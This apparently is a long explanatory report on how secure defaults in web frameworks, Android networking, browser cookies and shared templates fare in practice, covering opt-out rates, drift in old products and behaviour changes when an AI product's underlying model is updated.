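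The guarantee depends on assumptions that don't hold perfectly. JavaScript's type checking has gaps, and Wang and colleagues show a two-line trick that gets a dangerous link past the compiler. Kern describes another trick, in which a developer rebuilds untrusted text one character at a time from letters written in the source code, so the result counts as trusted. In his experience this isn't a significant problem, because such code is so obviously inappropriate that Google's developers are very unlikely to write it. Safe Coding protects against honest mistakes, and Kern doesn't recommend relying on it where developers might be malicious.

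### Nine versions of one website

Google's figures come from one unusual company. Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), studied something closer to an experiment, a programming contest run by other researchers in which nine professional teams built the same website. Each team had 30 hours to build a site where people take a personality test and find others they might like to meet. Three teams used Java, three used Perl and three used PHP, and each chose its own frameworks. The organisers didn't mention security.

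Finifter read the code of all nine sites in random order, looking for flaws, and confirmed each suspected flaw by attacking the site. The researchers also ran an automated attack tool and checked its findings by hand. Reading the code found 71 flaws and the tool found 39, for a total of 91. Only 19 were found by both methods, so there were probably others that neither caught. Every site had at least four flaws, and one had 33.

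The researchers then rated how much each team's frameworks helped prevent each type of flaw. Besides opt-out protection, the ratings included "always on" protection, which developers couldn't remove without abandoning the framework, and "opt-in" protection, which was off by default but covered the whole site once enabled. With "manual" support, developers had to call a protective function every time they needed it.

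For three types of flaw, a site was either protected throughout or not at all:

| Protection against | Support from the framework | Sites | Sites with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged requests | None | 7 | 7 |
| | Manual | 1 | 0 |
| | Always on | 1 | 0 |
| Insecure login sessions | None | 2 | 2 |
| | Opt-in | 3 | 0 |
| | Opt-out | 4 | 0 |
| Insecure password storage | None | 4 | 3 |
| | Opt-in | 4 | 4 |
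| | Opt-out | 1 | 0 |

Across the three types, the flaw appeared in none of the 6 cases where protection was on by default, in 4 of the 7 where developers had to switch it on, and in 12 of the 13 where the framework offered nothing. All three teams with opt-in session protection had secure sessions, but none of the four with opt-in password protection stored passwords securely. A likely reason is that a site with logins needs some way to manage sessions, so developers come across the framework's version, whereas a site that stores passwords badly still appears to work.

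XSS and SQL injection can occur many times in one site, and almost all the frameworks in this study offered either manual support or none. Finifter and Wagner found no significant difference between manual support and no support. For 37 of the 91 flaws, the team's framework included a manual function that would have prevented the flaw. For 30 of the 91, the developers had used the right function correctly elsewhere in the same site, so they knew what to do but forgot or didn't bother.

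The study covered only nine sites. The two that were safe from forged requests were also the only two whose frameworks offered any protection against them. If protection had made no difference, the chance of such an exact match would have been 1 in 36, because there are 36 ways to pick two sites from nine. The result for login sessions has the same probability. But the researchers tested 19 hypotheses, so they could expect about one to look significant by luck, and they call even their strongest results only suggestive. One of the two sites that were safe from forged requests had only manual support, so that result is evidence for having some protection but doesn't show that automatic protection is better. The study also had no data on automatic protection against XSS, the flaw that Google later almost eliminated.

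### Forged requests in 44 frameworks

A default can also contain mistakes. Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino, in *Where We Stand (or Fall)* (2021), examined how 44 popular web frameworks defend against cross-site request forgery. In this kind of attack, a customer who is logged in to the retailer's site visits an attacker's page, which can make the customer's browser send the retailer a request to, for example, change the delivery address. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that proves the customer is logged in, so the request looks genuine. The usual defence is to put a secret random value, called a token, in every real form and reject requests without it, which works because the attacker's page doesn't have the token.

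The defence was on by default in 11 of the 44 frameworks. Another 17 had one built in, but developers had to enable it. The remaining 16 had none, including Express, Flask and Spring, the most popular frameworks for JavaScript, Python and Java. The documentation recommended a separate library for 11 of these 16 and suggested nothing for the other five. Even when the defence was on by default, developers usually had some work to do, such as adding the token to their forms. Only Meteor needed no extra code.

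Likaj and colleagues found 157 security risks in 37 of the frameworks. Of these, 140 would matter only in certain circumstances, such as if a developer chose a weak secret key. The other 17 were directly exploitable even if the application's developers had done nothing wrong, and in three frameworks an attacker could bypass the defence completely.

One of the three, Vert.x-Web, compared the token in the customer's cookie with the copy on the server but never checked the token in the form. Since the browser attaches cookies automatically, forged requests always passed. In CakePHP, an attacker could give a request an invented method name, and the framework would skip the check because it covered only certain names. CakePHP's setup tool also gave every new application the same secret key.

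Other weaknesses came from disagreements about whose job it was to prevent a mistake. Web requests have a method, and by convention the GET method only reads information, so 25 frameworks didn't check GET requests for a token. If one of the retailer's developers let customers cancel an order through a GET link, these defaults wouldn't protect those requests. When Likaj and colleagues reported this, some maintainers added protection, but others worried this would encourage developers to misuse GET. The maintainers of CakePHP and Vert.x-Web fixed a problem with weak secret keys, but those of Flask and Express questioned whether checking the keys was their responsibility. Maintainers decided not to act on 43 of the 157 risks.

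Framework maintainers have much less control than Google's central teams, since they can't stop a release or see the applications that people build. The study examined the frameworks rather than finished applications, so it doesn't establish whether sites built on the 11 frameworks with the defence on by default suffer fewer forged requests. It does show how a shared default concentrates risk, because the mistake in Vert.x-Web exposed every application that relied on its check, rather than the single site that a mistake by one retailer's developer would expose.

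### Forty students and a password database

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports a controlled experiment on what developers do when safety depends on their own decision. In it, 40 computer-science students wrote the part of a website that stores users' passwords. A secure site stores only a scrambled version of each password, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. The researchers told half the students to store the passwords securely and told the others that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use.

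Of the 20 students given the security instruction, 14 at least attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the 20 who weren't given it. If the instruction had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 4,000 experiments.

Half the students used Spring with ready-made functions for secure password storage, and the other half had to write everything themselves. The researchers concluded that ready-made functions weren't enough as long as developers had to decide to use them. This fits the result of the programming contest, where the four professional teams whose frameworks had opt-in password protection all stored passwords insecurely.

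The experiment varied the instructions students received, and neither framework stored passwords securely by default. It shows how rarely students choose security unprompted, but it doesn't measure how much a secure default would have helped. Experienced developers might do better without a reminder, though the professionals' results in the contest give little reason to expect that.

### Which feature did the work?

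The protections that worked best didn't depend on a developer deciding to be safe. The evidence for this is fairly consistent. It includes students who didn't think about passwords and professionals who neutralised text in one place but forgot to do so in another.

But protection also has to be correct. Vert.x-Web's check ran without any further decision from the developer and still let forged requests through. In *Fighting Against XSS Attacks*, some participants neutralised text as it entered the program instead of as it left, and the library didn't warn them. Google's compiler gives an immediate error when a developer makes this kind of mistake. Google's experts also have little enough risky code to examine that they have a realistic chance of finding an error like the one in Vert.x-Web.

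Google's system therefore combines protection that needs no decision from the developer with rules that a machine can check. It is the only system here with evidence of a fall to almost zero, but the data aren't enough to determine how much each feature contributed. Before 2018, Google had its safe types but ran the compile-time checks only on selected projects that opted in. Comparing those projects with others that had the safe types but no checks might have separated the two effects. However, Wang and colleagues give before-and-after figures for only one product.

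Other companies may find it hard to copy both features. Wang and colleagues list four things that make their system easier to adopt: mandatory code review, a shared repository that a small security team can read, owners who must approve changes to certain files, and a single set of build tools. A single project can use the open-source versions of Google's tools without all of these. But if the retailer's hundred products are in separate repositories with different build tools, its platform team would have to introduce the check many times and couldn't easily tell which products had removed it.

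Some rules are also much harder to check by machine. Finifter and Wagner found no framework that automatically prevented unauthorized access, because each application needs its own policy on who may see what. A compiler can stop the retailer's assistant from putting a customer's text into a database command, but it can't check whether a customer should see a particular order unless somebody has written down the rule. Good behaviour by an AI model may be even harder to turn into a rule that a compiler could check.

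## How often do developers switch a safe default off, and why?

In 2018 Google made encrypted connections the default for Android apps. Two research groups later examined the settings of apps in Google Play. Their counts imply that only about 54% of the apps with this default kept it in 2020. Independent developers made these apps, so the result describes an open ecosystem and not teams inside one company.

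### How the Android default works

An app can exchange data with a server over HTTPS, which encrypts the data, or over HTTP, which sends it as readable text, called cleartext. If the retailer's shopping app used HTTP, a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi could read a customer's password or alter an order on its way to the server.

Google tightened Android's rules on cleartext (unencrypted) traffic in steps. In 2015, Android 6 gave developers a one-line setting in the manifest, the file that describes an app to the phone, to declare whether the app may use cleartext. In 2016, Android 7 added the Network Security Configuration, a separate file with finer settings. Both versions still allowed HTTP by default. In August 2018, Android 9 began blocking HTTP unless an app's developer had explicitly permitted it. The Android Developers Blog (2018) told developers whose apps already encrypted every connection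 that they had "nothing to do".

The strict default covers only apps that target Android 9 or later. An app's target is the Android version its developer has prepared it for. Apps with an older target keep the older behaviour so that they don't break. Google Play began to require the newer target for new apps in August 2019 and for updates that November.

A developer can reverse the default in two ways. The quick way is to add `android:usesCleartextTraffic="true"` to the manifest, which permits HTTP to every server. The other is to write a configuration file, such as this one for the retailer's app:

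```
<network-security-config>
  <base-config cleartextTrafficPermitted="false" />
  <domain-config cleartextTrafficPermitted="true">
    <domain>old-courier.example</domain>
  </domain-config>
</network-security-config>
```

This file blocks HTTP except to one courier's server. Changing `false` to `true` in the second line would permit HTTP everywhere. If an app has a configuration file, Android ignores the line in the manifest.

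### Why "89% weaken it" and "most keep it" are both true

Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, examined 1,335,322 free apps collected up to March 2020. Of the 99,212 apps with a configuration file, 88.87% had settings weaker than Android's defaults, mostly because they permitted HTTP.

That percentage overstates how often developers reject the default, because it counts only apps with a file, and a developer who is happy with the default has no reason to write one. The timing fits this explanation. Android had supported the file since 2016, but few apps used it until early 2019, after Android 9 began to block HTTP. Google built the file partly so developers could tighten security, for example with certificate pinning, in which an app accepts only the server certificates its developer has listed. Only 0.67% of the apps with a file used it for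 that.

Of the 565,910 apps with the strict default, 88,854 (16%) had a file. The share is 7% across the whole collection, which includes many apps that target older versions, where HTTP works without a file.

Even this leaves out the quick way. Oltrogge and colleagues found another 174,369 apps with the strict default that permitted HTTP through the manifest, about twice as many as did so through a file. The two groups together give

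(84,060 + 174,369) / 565,910 ≈ 0.46

| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with a file that weaken a default | 88,174 / 99,212 | 89% |
| All apps that have a file | 99,212 / 1,335,322 | 7% |
| Apps with the strict default that have a file | 88,854 / 565,910 | 16% |
| Apps with the strict default that permit HTTP in a file | 84,060 / 565,910 | 15% |
| Apps with the strict default that permit HTTP in either way | 258,429 / 565,910 | 46% |

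So most apps do keep the default, but only just. Anyone who counted only the files would have put the share kept at 85%.

Possemato and Fratantonio (2020), in *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android*, studied 125,419 apps with at least 10,000 installations each, collected in mid-2019, before Google Play required the strict default for updates. They found a policy, in either the manifest or a file, in 16,332 apps. They report in their introduction that more than 97% of these permitted cleartext, but their detailed counts give 13,847 apps, or 85%. The 97% figure matches only the 7,605 apps that used the manifest. Both percentages have the same problem as the 89% figure, since they leave out developers who never touched the settings.

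In spring 2020 they were able to download 108,542 of the same apps again. By then, 65,722 targeted Android 9 or later, and 35,789 blocked cleartext entirely. If nearly all the apps that blocked cleartext had the strict default, then about 54% of apps with that default kept it, again matching the first calculation. This is a useful check but not a very independent one, because both groups studied the same store at nearly the same time.

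Google's own figure is far higher. Bonné and Brubaker (2019), in *An Update on Android TLS Adoption*, reported that 90% of apps targeting Android 9 or later encrypted their traffic by default. They didn't explain which apps they counted or how. They may have counted apps with exceptions for a few named servers as still encrypting by default, but doing the same with Oltrogge and colleagues' numbers would raise the share that kept the default only from 54% to 59%. The rest of the gap has no obvious explanation.

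Smaller, more recent studies show that the practice has continued. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) found that around 20% of the shopping apps it examined sent cleartext data. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found three health-chatbot apps whose configuration files allowed cleartext data, in one case for the app's own server.

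### How much harm does an opt-out do?

An app that permits HTTP doesn't necessarily use it. Oltrogge and colleagues installed 20 random apps that had switched HTTP back on, watched their traffic, and found that 13 sent user data in cleartext. Much of it was advertising, tracking and debugging data, including identifiers for the phone, but a school app and an app for controlling a front door sent usernames and passwords. Because the sample was only 20 apps, the true share of such apps that send user data in cleartext could be from about 43% to 82%.

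Some exceptions are harmless. Facebook's advertising library, for example, needs HTTP to connect to 127.0.0.1, the address a phone uses to reach itself. Possemato and Fratantonio found this exception in 1,113 apps and considered it safe. But permitting HTTP everywhere is a risk even for an app that encrypts all its connections. If one of its developers later types `http` instead of `https` by mistake, the phone will allow an unencrypted connection that the default would have blocked.

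The counts also give every app equal weight, regardless of how many users it has. Among apps with more than 50,000 downloads, between 11% and 47% had a configuration file, depending on how many downloads they had, compared with 7% of all apps. WhatsApp, YouTube and Gmail, each with more than five billion downloads, used theirs to permit HTTP. Google owns two of those three, so inexperience can't be the only reason developers opt out.

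### Why developers opt out

Neither group asked developers why they switched the default off, so the reasons given here are inferred from the apps and from the instructions that developers had followed. The simplest reason is that the strict default stops an app from working if the app relies on a server that supports only HTTP. Permitting HTTP is much quicker than persuading the server's owner to upgrade.

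A second default in the same file suggests that developers are much more likely to switch a default off when it breaks their apps. Since Android 7, apps no longer trust certificates that somebody has added to the phone. A certificate is how a server proves its identity, and a person with access to the phone could add a false one to spy on its encrypted traffic. Only 8,606 of the 1,098,479 apps with this default reversed it in their files, which is less than 1%. (Oltrogge and colleagues report 8.67%, but that is a share of only the apps with a file.) Hardly any finished app needs these extra certificates, whereas many rely on an HTTP server. Developers could also weaken certificate checks in their own code, so the true share of opt-outs is higher.

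Many of the HTTP exceptions were unnecessary. Oltrogge and colleagues tested the servers that developers had named in their exceptions and found that in 8,935 apps, those servers, including google.com and facebook.com, supported encryption. The researchers conclude that weakening the default was usually unnecessary, but these apps are only about a quarter of those with exceptions for named servers. Developers of the other apps may have had good reasons.

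Developers also copied settings without adapting them. MoPub, an advertising library, published a sample file that permitted HTTP everywhere except to example.com, a placeholder address that no real app needs. Oltrogge and colleagues found the sample unchanged in 1,609 apps. Possemato and Fratantonio traced other copied files to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and to Google's own documentation. Some of these files set up certificate pinning for example.com, or with a dummy value, the letter B repeated 44 times. A developer who copies such a file may think it adds protection when it doesn't.

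### What the advertising libraries asked for

Many free apps earn money by including an advertising library, ready-made code that fetches and displays ads. Possemato and Fratantonio read the instructions and sample code for 29 of the most widely used libraries. The makers of 12 told developers to change their apps' security settings. Facebook asked only for the harmless exception, and the other 11 asked developers to allow cleartext throughout the app. Two of those, HeyZap and Appodeal, also asked developers to make their apps trust certificates added to the phone, for no apparent reason.

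None of the 11 explained the risk. Some had developers copy a sample manifest without mentioning that it contained the setting. The instructions for Du Apps said the change was "required for target SDK 28" (Android 9), but Android 9 did not require it.

The libraries' makers, though, can't list in advance all the servers that ads will come from or guarantee that they all use HTTPS. When an app requests an ad, advertisers bid for the space in an automatic auction, and the winner's content may come from a server that the library's maker has never heard of.

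To see how often the problem arose in practice, Possemato and Fratantonio ran Hunter Assassin, a game that includes MoPub, ten times for ten minutes each and recorded which part of the game opened each connection. MoPub contacted 83 domains and used HTTPS for 82 of them. The exception was one of MoPub's own servers, from which it loaded an image over HTTP. MoPub's requirement therefore removed a protection from the whole app, although only one image used HTTP in this test. The test covered a single game, and other ads might have needed HTTP.

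The libraries' instructions account for only a small part of the opt-outs. In the 2020 collection, 76% of the apps with one of these libraries permitted cleartext, compared with 66% of the others. Possemato and Fratantonio detected the libraries in 9,645 apps, so even if the libraries caused the entire difference, they would account for fewer than 1,000 apps out of 108,542. The real number is probably higher, because the detection tool misses some libraries and a developer may remove a library but leave its exception in place.

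### Blanket and narrow exceptions

Developers who opted out usually did so for the whole app. Of the 258,429 apps in Oltrogge and colleagues' data that permitted HTTP despite the strict default, 231,492 (about 90%) permitted it for every server. The rest limited the exception to named servers.

iPhone developers also preferred blanket exceptions to narrow ones. Apple's equivalent default, App Transport Security, also blocks unencrypted connections. SecurityWeek reported a 2019 count by Wandera, a mobile-security firm, of 30,000 apps that employees commonly used. About 68% had switched the protection off globally, and only 5.3% used the more precise settings. According to The Mac Observer, advertising networks including MoPub and Google's AdMob recommended disabling it completely so that ads would load. Wandera sells security products, and its sample isn't comparable with either Android collection.

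Developers choose the blanket exception partly because it is easier to write. On Android it takes one line, and the developer doesn't need to know which servers the app contacts. A developer who includes an advertising library can't know this, so they can't use Android's narrow exception, which applies only to servers listed by name.

Possemato and Fratantonio's remedy was an exception for one library. They added a new kind of entry to the configuration file:

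```
<base-config cleartextTrafficPermitted="false" />
<package-config>
  <package name="com.adlib.unsafe"
           cleartextTrafficPermitted="true" />
</package-config>
```

When part of an app tries to open an HTTP connection, the networking code checks with Android whether the app permits it. The modified version of Android first checks which functions led to the request. If any belong to the advertising library, Android applies the library's rule, and otherwise it applies the rule for the rest of the app. This lets the ad load over HTTP without allowing the app's login page to do the same.

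The change took fewer than 30 lines of code and worked with existing apps. It slowed each check from 0.004 to 0.30 milliseconds, a negligible delay compared with the time a network connection takes. But the chain of functions can be misleading when a library passes work to another part of the program, and a malicious library could evade the rule. Possemato and Fratantonio tested the speed of the change, but not whether developers would choose it over the one-line switch.

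The same design choice arises with the retailer's filter for personal data. Suppose a courier needs customers' phone numbers, and the filter removes them. If the filter has only an on-off switch, the assistant's team has to expose names and addresses too to let the phone numbers through. An exception for phone numbers sent to that courier would leave the rest of the filter working.

Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, the documentation for Android 17, announces that a future release will deprecate the manifest setting that permits HTTP throughout an app. It advises developers to move to a configuration file, where they can permit HTTP only for named servers. Help Net Security's *Android 17 beta brings privacy, security, and performance changes* had described a stronger measure, under which the manifest setting alone would no longer permit HTTP in apps that target Android 17, but Google's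 documentation mentions only the planned deprecation. A configuration file can also permit HTTP everywhere, so some developers may just replace one blanket exception with another.

Google made the opt-out from one Android default temporary, though that default concerns screen layout rather than security. Android 16 began to override apps' restrictions on how they fit large screens but let developers opt out. Android 17 removes that opt-out for apps that target it, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*. A temporary opt-out gives developers time to fix what a new default breaks without making the exception permanent.

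### What Google Play's checks missed

An app store can also try to reject unsafe apps. Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that Google Play would block apps with certain dangerous certificate-checking code. An app that accepts any certificate will set up an encrypted connection with an attacker, so this code can defeat the encryption even if the developer leaves the default unchanged.

Oltrogge and colleagues submitted 18 test apps containing such code, and Google Play blocked two. It accepted apps that checked no certificates at all, including one where the researchers had named the code "TrustAllTrustManager". One of the blocked apps ignored every certificate error in its built-in browser, but Google Play accepted the same code behind a debugging switch. The other contained an old version of a crash-reporting library whose dangerous code the app never ran.

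The researchers then scanned 15,000 random apps from the store with CryptoGuard, a publicly available tool, and found vulnerable certificate-checking code in 5,511 (37%). CryptoGuard can't determine whether an app ever runs the code, so fewer apps may have been open to attack. But it detects the kinds of code in the test apps, which suggests that Google Play could have caught far more than it did.

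The default could also fail in code that developers hadn't written. Android relies on networking libraries to enforce the cleartext setting, and Possemato and Fratantonio found that three of ten popular libraries didn't. An app with one of these libraries could keep the default and still send data over HTTP. In the chain of four factors, such an app counts towards the share kept, but the default's effectiveness there is close to zero.

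### A browser default that few websites switched off

Developers opt out of one browser default much less often. This default, for a cookie's SameSite setting, is a further defence against forged requests, which only work if the browser attaches the customer's login cookie. The setting controls when browsers attach a cookie to requests that come from other sites. `Strict` means never. `Lax` allows it when the customer follows an ordinary link, but not when another site submits a form or displays the retailer's content in its own page. `None` always allows it, which is how cookies used to work.

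Chrome made `Lax` the default for the SameSite cookie setting in February 2020. Khodayari and Pellegrino surveyed the 500,000 most popular websites for *The State of the SameSite* and found that 80.7% of those with usable data relied on the browser's default in March 2021. Another 18,640 sites used `None`, which turns the protection off. That is 3.7% of the full list, or about 4.3% of the sites with data, but among the top 1,000 sites the share using `None` was 18%.

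One likely reason for the low rate is that most websites don't need other sites to send their cookies, so the default broke nothing for them. To study sites that do need this, Khodayari and Pellegrino picked 633 cross-site requests that the new default could affect. By February 2021, the sites' developers had adapted 81% of the requests, and the other 19% no longer worked. More than three quarters of the broken requests were for advertising and tracking.

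Google had also made the change gradually. Chrome began warning developers in September 2019, and Google withdrew the new default in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, before restoring it in July. Chrome also kept a temporary exception for logins that pass through another company, such as "Sign in with Google". For the first two minutes after a site sets a cookie without a SameSite setting, Chrome still attaches it to forms that other sites submit. Only one of the 81 login requests in the sample broke. But an attacker could exploit the exception by triggering a new login and then forging a request within two minutes. Khodayari and Pellegrino found that 49% of the top 10,000 sites used login services that allowed this attack.

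Another difference from Android is that developers set SameSite for each cookie, so a site can make an exception for one cookie without weakening the others. In Web Almanac's *Cookies*, a survey of the million most popular sites in July 2025, 11% of the cookies that sites set for themselves used `None`. Nearly 100% of cookies from other companies, many of them advertisers, used it. A cookie can't track people from site to site unless it uses `None`, so the higher share doesn't show that those companies considered the default and rejected it.

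Some sites may also have weakened the browser's safe default unknowingly, because their web framework overrode it with a less safe one. Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 25 frameworks and found that 24% could set cookies to `None` unless the developer chose otherwise.

### Which of these causes can an employer remove?

A company often controls both an app and the server it connects to. If a retailer's app needs HTTP because the order server is old, the retailer can upgrade the server and then block HTTP. Google Play can't upgrade developers' servers, but Google does set deadlines and warn developers about risky settings before they publish.

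An employer also has more power than an app store to resist demands from outside suppliers. It can forbid a library in all its products, or pay for a version that works with the safe setting. The developer of a free app may depend on an advertising network for income, and so has a strong reason to follow the network's instructions over Google's. A store could reject every app that follows such instructions, but that would bring it into conflict with both developers and advertisers. Apple announced that it would require App Transport Security from January 2017, then postponed the requirement indefinitely. An employer loses its advantage if it depends on a supplier as much as the app developer depends on the advertising network.

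Copied advice is easier to fix inside a company. A platform team with access to the code can fix its own template, search for copies of the old one and replace them. Google can fix its Android documentation, but it can't edit an advertising network's instructions or fix the 1,609 apps whose developers copied MoPub's sample.

Coarse switches are different because both Google and an internal platform team can fix them. Google controls the format of Android's configuration file and could have offered exceptions for single libraries. An internal team can likewise decide how precise its own exceptions are.

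An employer can also require a reason for each exception. Google's experts review each new exemption from the company's internal check against XSS, and fewer than 1% of its JavaScript files had one in 2020. No one had to approve the HTTP exceptions in Android apps. Review alone can't explain the gap between Google's figure and Android's 46%, because a file is a much smaller unit than an app, and Android developers often had no safe alternative when the server their app connected to belonged to someone else.

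## What happens to a default as products age?

A product can lose a protection without its team choosing to opt out. This drift lowers the share of defaults that are still current, and it takes four forms.

| Kind of drift | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Stale copy | The platform team adds a rule about refunds to its template, but the assistant keeps the prompt it copied earlier |
| Exemption | A stricter filter becomes the default for new products, while existing ones keep the old filter so that they don't break |
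| Local removal | A developer deletes a check while hunting for a bug and forgets to put it back |
| Change underneath | The supplier replaces the model, or the platform team changes the filter, and the same product behaves differently |

A change underneath can be especially hard to notice, because the product's own code looks exactly as it did before.

### How old are the copies?

*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examines a random sample of one in every thousand changes in a large archive of open-source projects. The sample contained 690,500 cases of developers copying files from one project to another. At the time of copying, the newest copied content had a median age of 229 days for templates and 91 days for configuration files. In 40% of the template cases, it was more than a year old.

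A new project can therefore start with a template that is already out of date. But old content isn't always outdated, since a good template may not have needed changes. The figures also stop at the moment of copying, so they don't show how far a copy falls behind afterwards.

He and colleagues tracked copied code with known security flaws. In 13,585 cases, they could date both the fix in the original and the later edit that removed the flawed version from the copy. The median delay between the two was 640 days. The typical delay may be longer, because this figure leaves out copies that nobody had repaired. One project, PointCloudLibrary, kept a flaw in code copied from the zlib library for nearly nine years. Most of these cases involved whole libraries, however, and templates might be fixed sooner or later than that.

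Repairs are slow partly because developers seldom record where a copy came from. Only 4.3% of all the copies had a traceable origin, and only 2.0% (0.3% for templates) had a version that someone could check against the original. A company can search its own code for exact copies of an old template, the only kind of copy that He and colleagues could detect, but that search misses any file that a team has since edited.

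Da Silva, Abbassi and colleagues (2026), in *GitHub Template Repositories*, found that some templates had few bugs or vulnerabilities while others had many. They warn that projects can inherit a template's flaws and outdated components. About two-thirds of the 14,780 templates in their dataset belong to individuals, who usually have no way to repair other people's projects.

### How Google checks 8,000 services

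Exempting older products from a new default can leave a large share of products without it. In the Android collection that Oltrogge and colleagues examined, 58% of the apps targeted older versions of Android, so they never received the strict default on unencrypted traffic. Some of those apps were probably abandoned, but any that people still use remain a risk.

At Google, too, new web applications get protections automatically from their framework, but somebody has to add them to existing ones, according to *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* (Weichselbaum, 2024). More than 300 of Google's public applications ran on its safest frameworks. But the company has more than 8,000 web services on almost 1,000 domains, in many programming languages, and its security team first had to find out which protections each one lacked.

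Spagnuolo, Dworken and colleagues, in *Security Signals*, describe the system that Google built for this. It relies on the fact that nearly all of Google's incoming web traffic passes through a shared entry point, called a reverse proxy, which forwards each request to the right service. The system works in five steps:

1. The entry point logs a random sample of traffic, usually 1% of a service's requests and 10% of those from employees. Employee traffic also reveals internal tools and products that haven't launched yet. For services with few visitors, the system can raise the rate.
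2. Some protections are visible in the response, as instructions to the browser. Others run inside the service, so Google's frameworks attach a hidden note to the response, recording, for example, whether the service checked for a forged request. The entry point saves the note and deletes it before the response leaves Google.
3. The system removes personal data, groups similar web addresses, and adds the owner of each service and the sensitivity of its domain.
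4. It produces a new table of results every day and searches it for broken rules. One rule might be that every page in a service must stop other websites from displaying it inside their own pages.
5. When a service breaks a rule, the system can alert the security team or the product team, and file a bug report with the service's owner.

If the retailer had this system and a developer removed the forged-request check from the page for changing a delivery address, the daily results would show requests to that page without the check. The owner would get a bug report even if nobody had noticed the deletion in the code.

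In slides about the system, also titled *Security Signals*, Spagnuolo (2025) explains that a missing note can mean either that the check didn't run or that the framework failed to record it. Engineers fix whichever it is and search again. The system can also miss pages that hardly anyone visits, and it finds a problem only once the code is running. Services outside the shared entry point are harder to see. For companies whose traffic takes many routes, Spagnuolo and colleagues suggest combining the logs of individual servers, which requires setting up more systems and keeping them consistent.

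Spagnuolo and colleagues show that a company can detect drift across thousands of services. They don't say how many lost protections the system has caught or how quickly owners restored them, so their account doesn't establish how common drift is.

### Bringing a new default to old code

Google added Trusted Types, a browser feature that stops pages from running untrusted text as code, to more than 600 services in two years. Its engineers rewrote code that the feature would have broken and prioritized the most sensitive domains, such as the one with Google's login page. They first ran the feature in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything, then introduced it in batches of similar services. Security Signals tracked which services had it.

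The security team could instead have filed hundreds of bug reports asking product teams to do the work. Weichselbaum is sceptical of this approach, and expects that for Content Security Policy it would mostly produce policies that attackers can get around. He recommends that security engineers make the change themselves across whole frameworks, and reports that 176 more services began enforcing Trusted Types in 2023.

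Six hundred is less than 8% of 8,000, although services that only return data don't need the feature because they have no pages to protect. But by mid-2024, Trusted Types covered more than 75% of Google's most sensitive applications, those where a serious flaw could let an attacker take over a user's account.

Google's frameworks for new applications already included the feature, but old services benefited little until a central team measured the gap and did much of the work to close it. Google also had the shared entry point, the ownership records and the engineers to do this. A company that only improves its template for new products should expect its old ones to stay as they are.

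### Netflix's long tail of old versions

A product gets a new version of a shared library, or of the retailer's wrapper, only when its team installs it. Bleifer's *Confidently Automating Changes Across a Diverse Fleet* mentions an internal Netflix library with 73 versions. Her team builds a system that edits the code of many services, tests the edits and proposes them to the services' owners. The system also accepts the edits itself where the owners and the rules allow.

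In 2024 Netflix engineers reported that as these automated campaigns multiplied, owners became less likely to accept the proposed changes, and accepted changes often never reached the running service. Owners had their own priorities and wanted to keep control of their software. Netflix surveyed them about their confidence in automatic changes, then spent months improving tests, monitoring and documentation. The engineers say teams now adopt platform libraries faster, but give no figure.

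Bleifer's team at Netflix sent a trivial change, an extra log message, to 120 services to see what would get in the way. It took 86 days to reach all of them, and 44% needed someone to step in. Some services had no listed contact, so nobody received the notifications. Proposed changes sat unread, and many services released new versions only rarely. Netflix corrected the contact details and removed approval steps that weren't preventing problems. A later campaign covering more than 2,000 services took 26 days, and 21% needed someone to step in.

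These delays can have a large effect on the share of products that are current. Suppose the retailer's platform team releases an improved filter every *T* days, and products install it at a steady pace over *d* days, where *d* is no longer than *T*. Averaged over time,

share still current = 1 − *d* / (2*T*)

If releases come every 90 days, a delay of 86 days gives a share of 52%, and a delay of 26 days gives 86%. The real share would be higher if most products updated early and only a few were slow. It would be lower if owners were more cautious about a new filter, which can break a product, than about a log message.

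The improvement at Netflix is impressive because the later campaign was far larger. But that campaign covered only about half of the company's 4,100 services, and its Python services were ones Netflix considered well tested. The remaining services may be harder to update. Netflix also hasn't reached its goal of one week for ordinary changes and two days for critical vulnerabilities.

Spotify likewise stopped waiting for teams to opt in. It keeps a central list of library versions that work together, and it generated a code change to move each backend service to that list. If the tests passed, it merged the change automatically. Spotify reports very high adoption, though it could make these changes only because it had access to every team's code.

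### When the model changes

An AI product usually depends on another company's model, and a new version of that model can change how the product behaves even if nobody edits the prompt. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested this with three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 test questions, 50 times each, and changed only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be explained by chance.

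On 300 instruction-following tests, the average score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but scores on 25 of the tests got reliably worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points, with scores getting worse on 40 tests and better on 20. Almost all of the drop in the average disappeared when the scoring ignored small formatting differences.

Small differences in format can still matter. If the retailer's refund check is written for a one-word answer and the new model adds an explanation, the check may fail. Xu and Wu chose difficult tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so reliable changes are probably rarer in routine work.

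Behaviour that a prompt never asks for is especially likely to get worse when the model changes. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to get substantially worse. One update made GPT-4o 14% less likely to mention customer-support information. If the retailer's assistant refuses to discuss other customers' orders only because the current model happens to be cautious, the platform team should write that rule down before the model changes.

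Explicit instructions can also need updating when a product changes models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how a company had to revise the prompts in its search product for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had warned that this model followed instructions more literally and inferred fewer unstated rules, so prompts written for other models might not work immediately.

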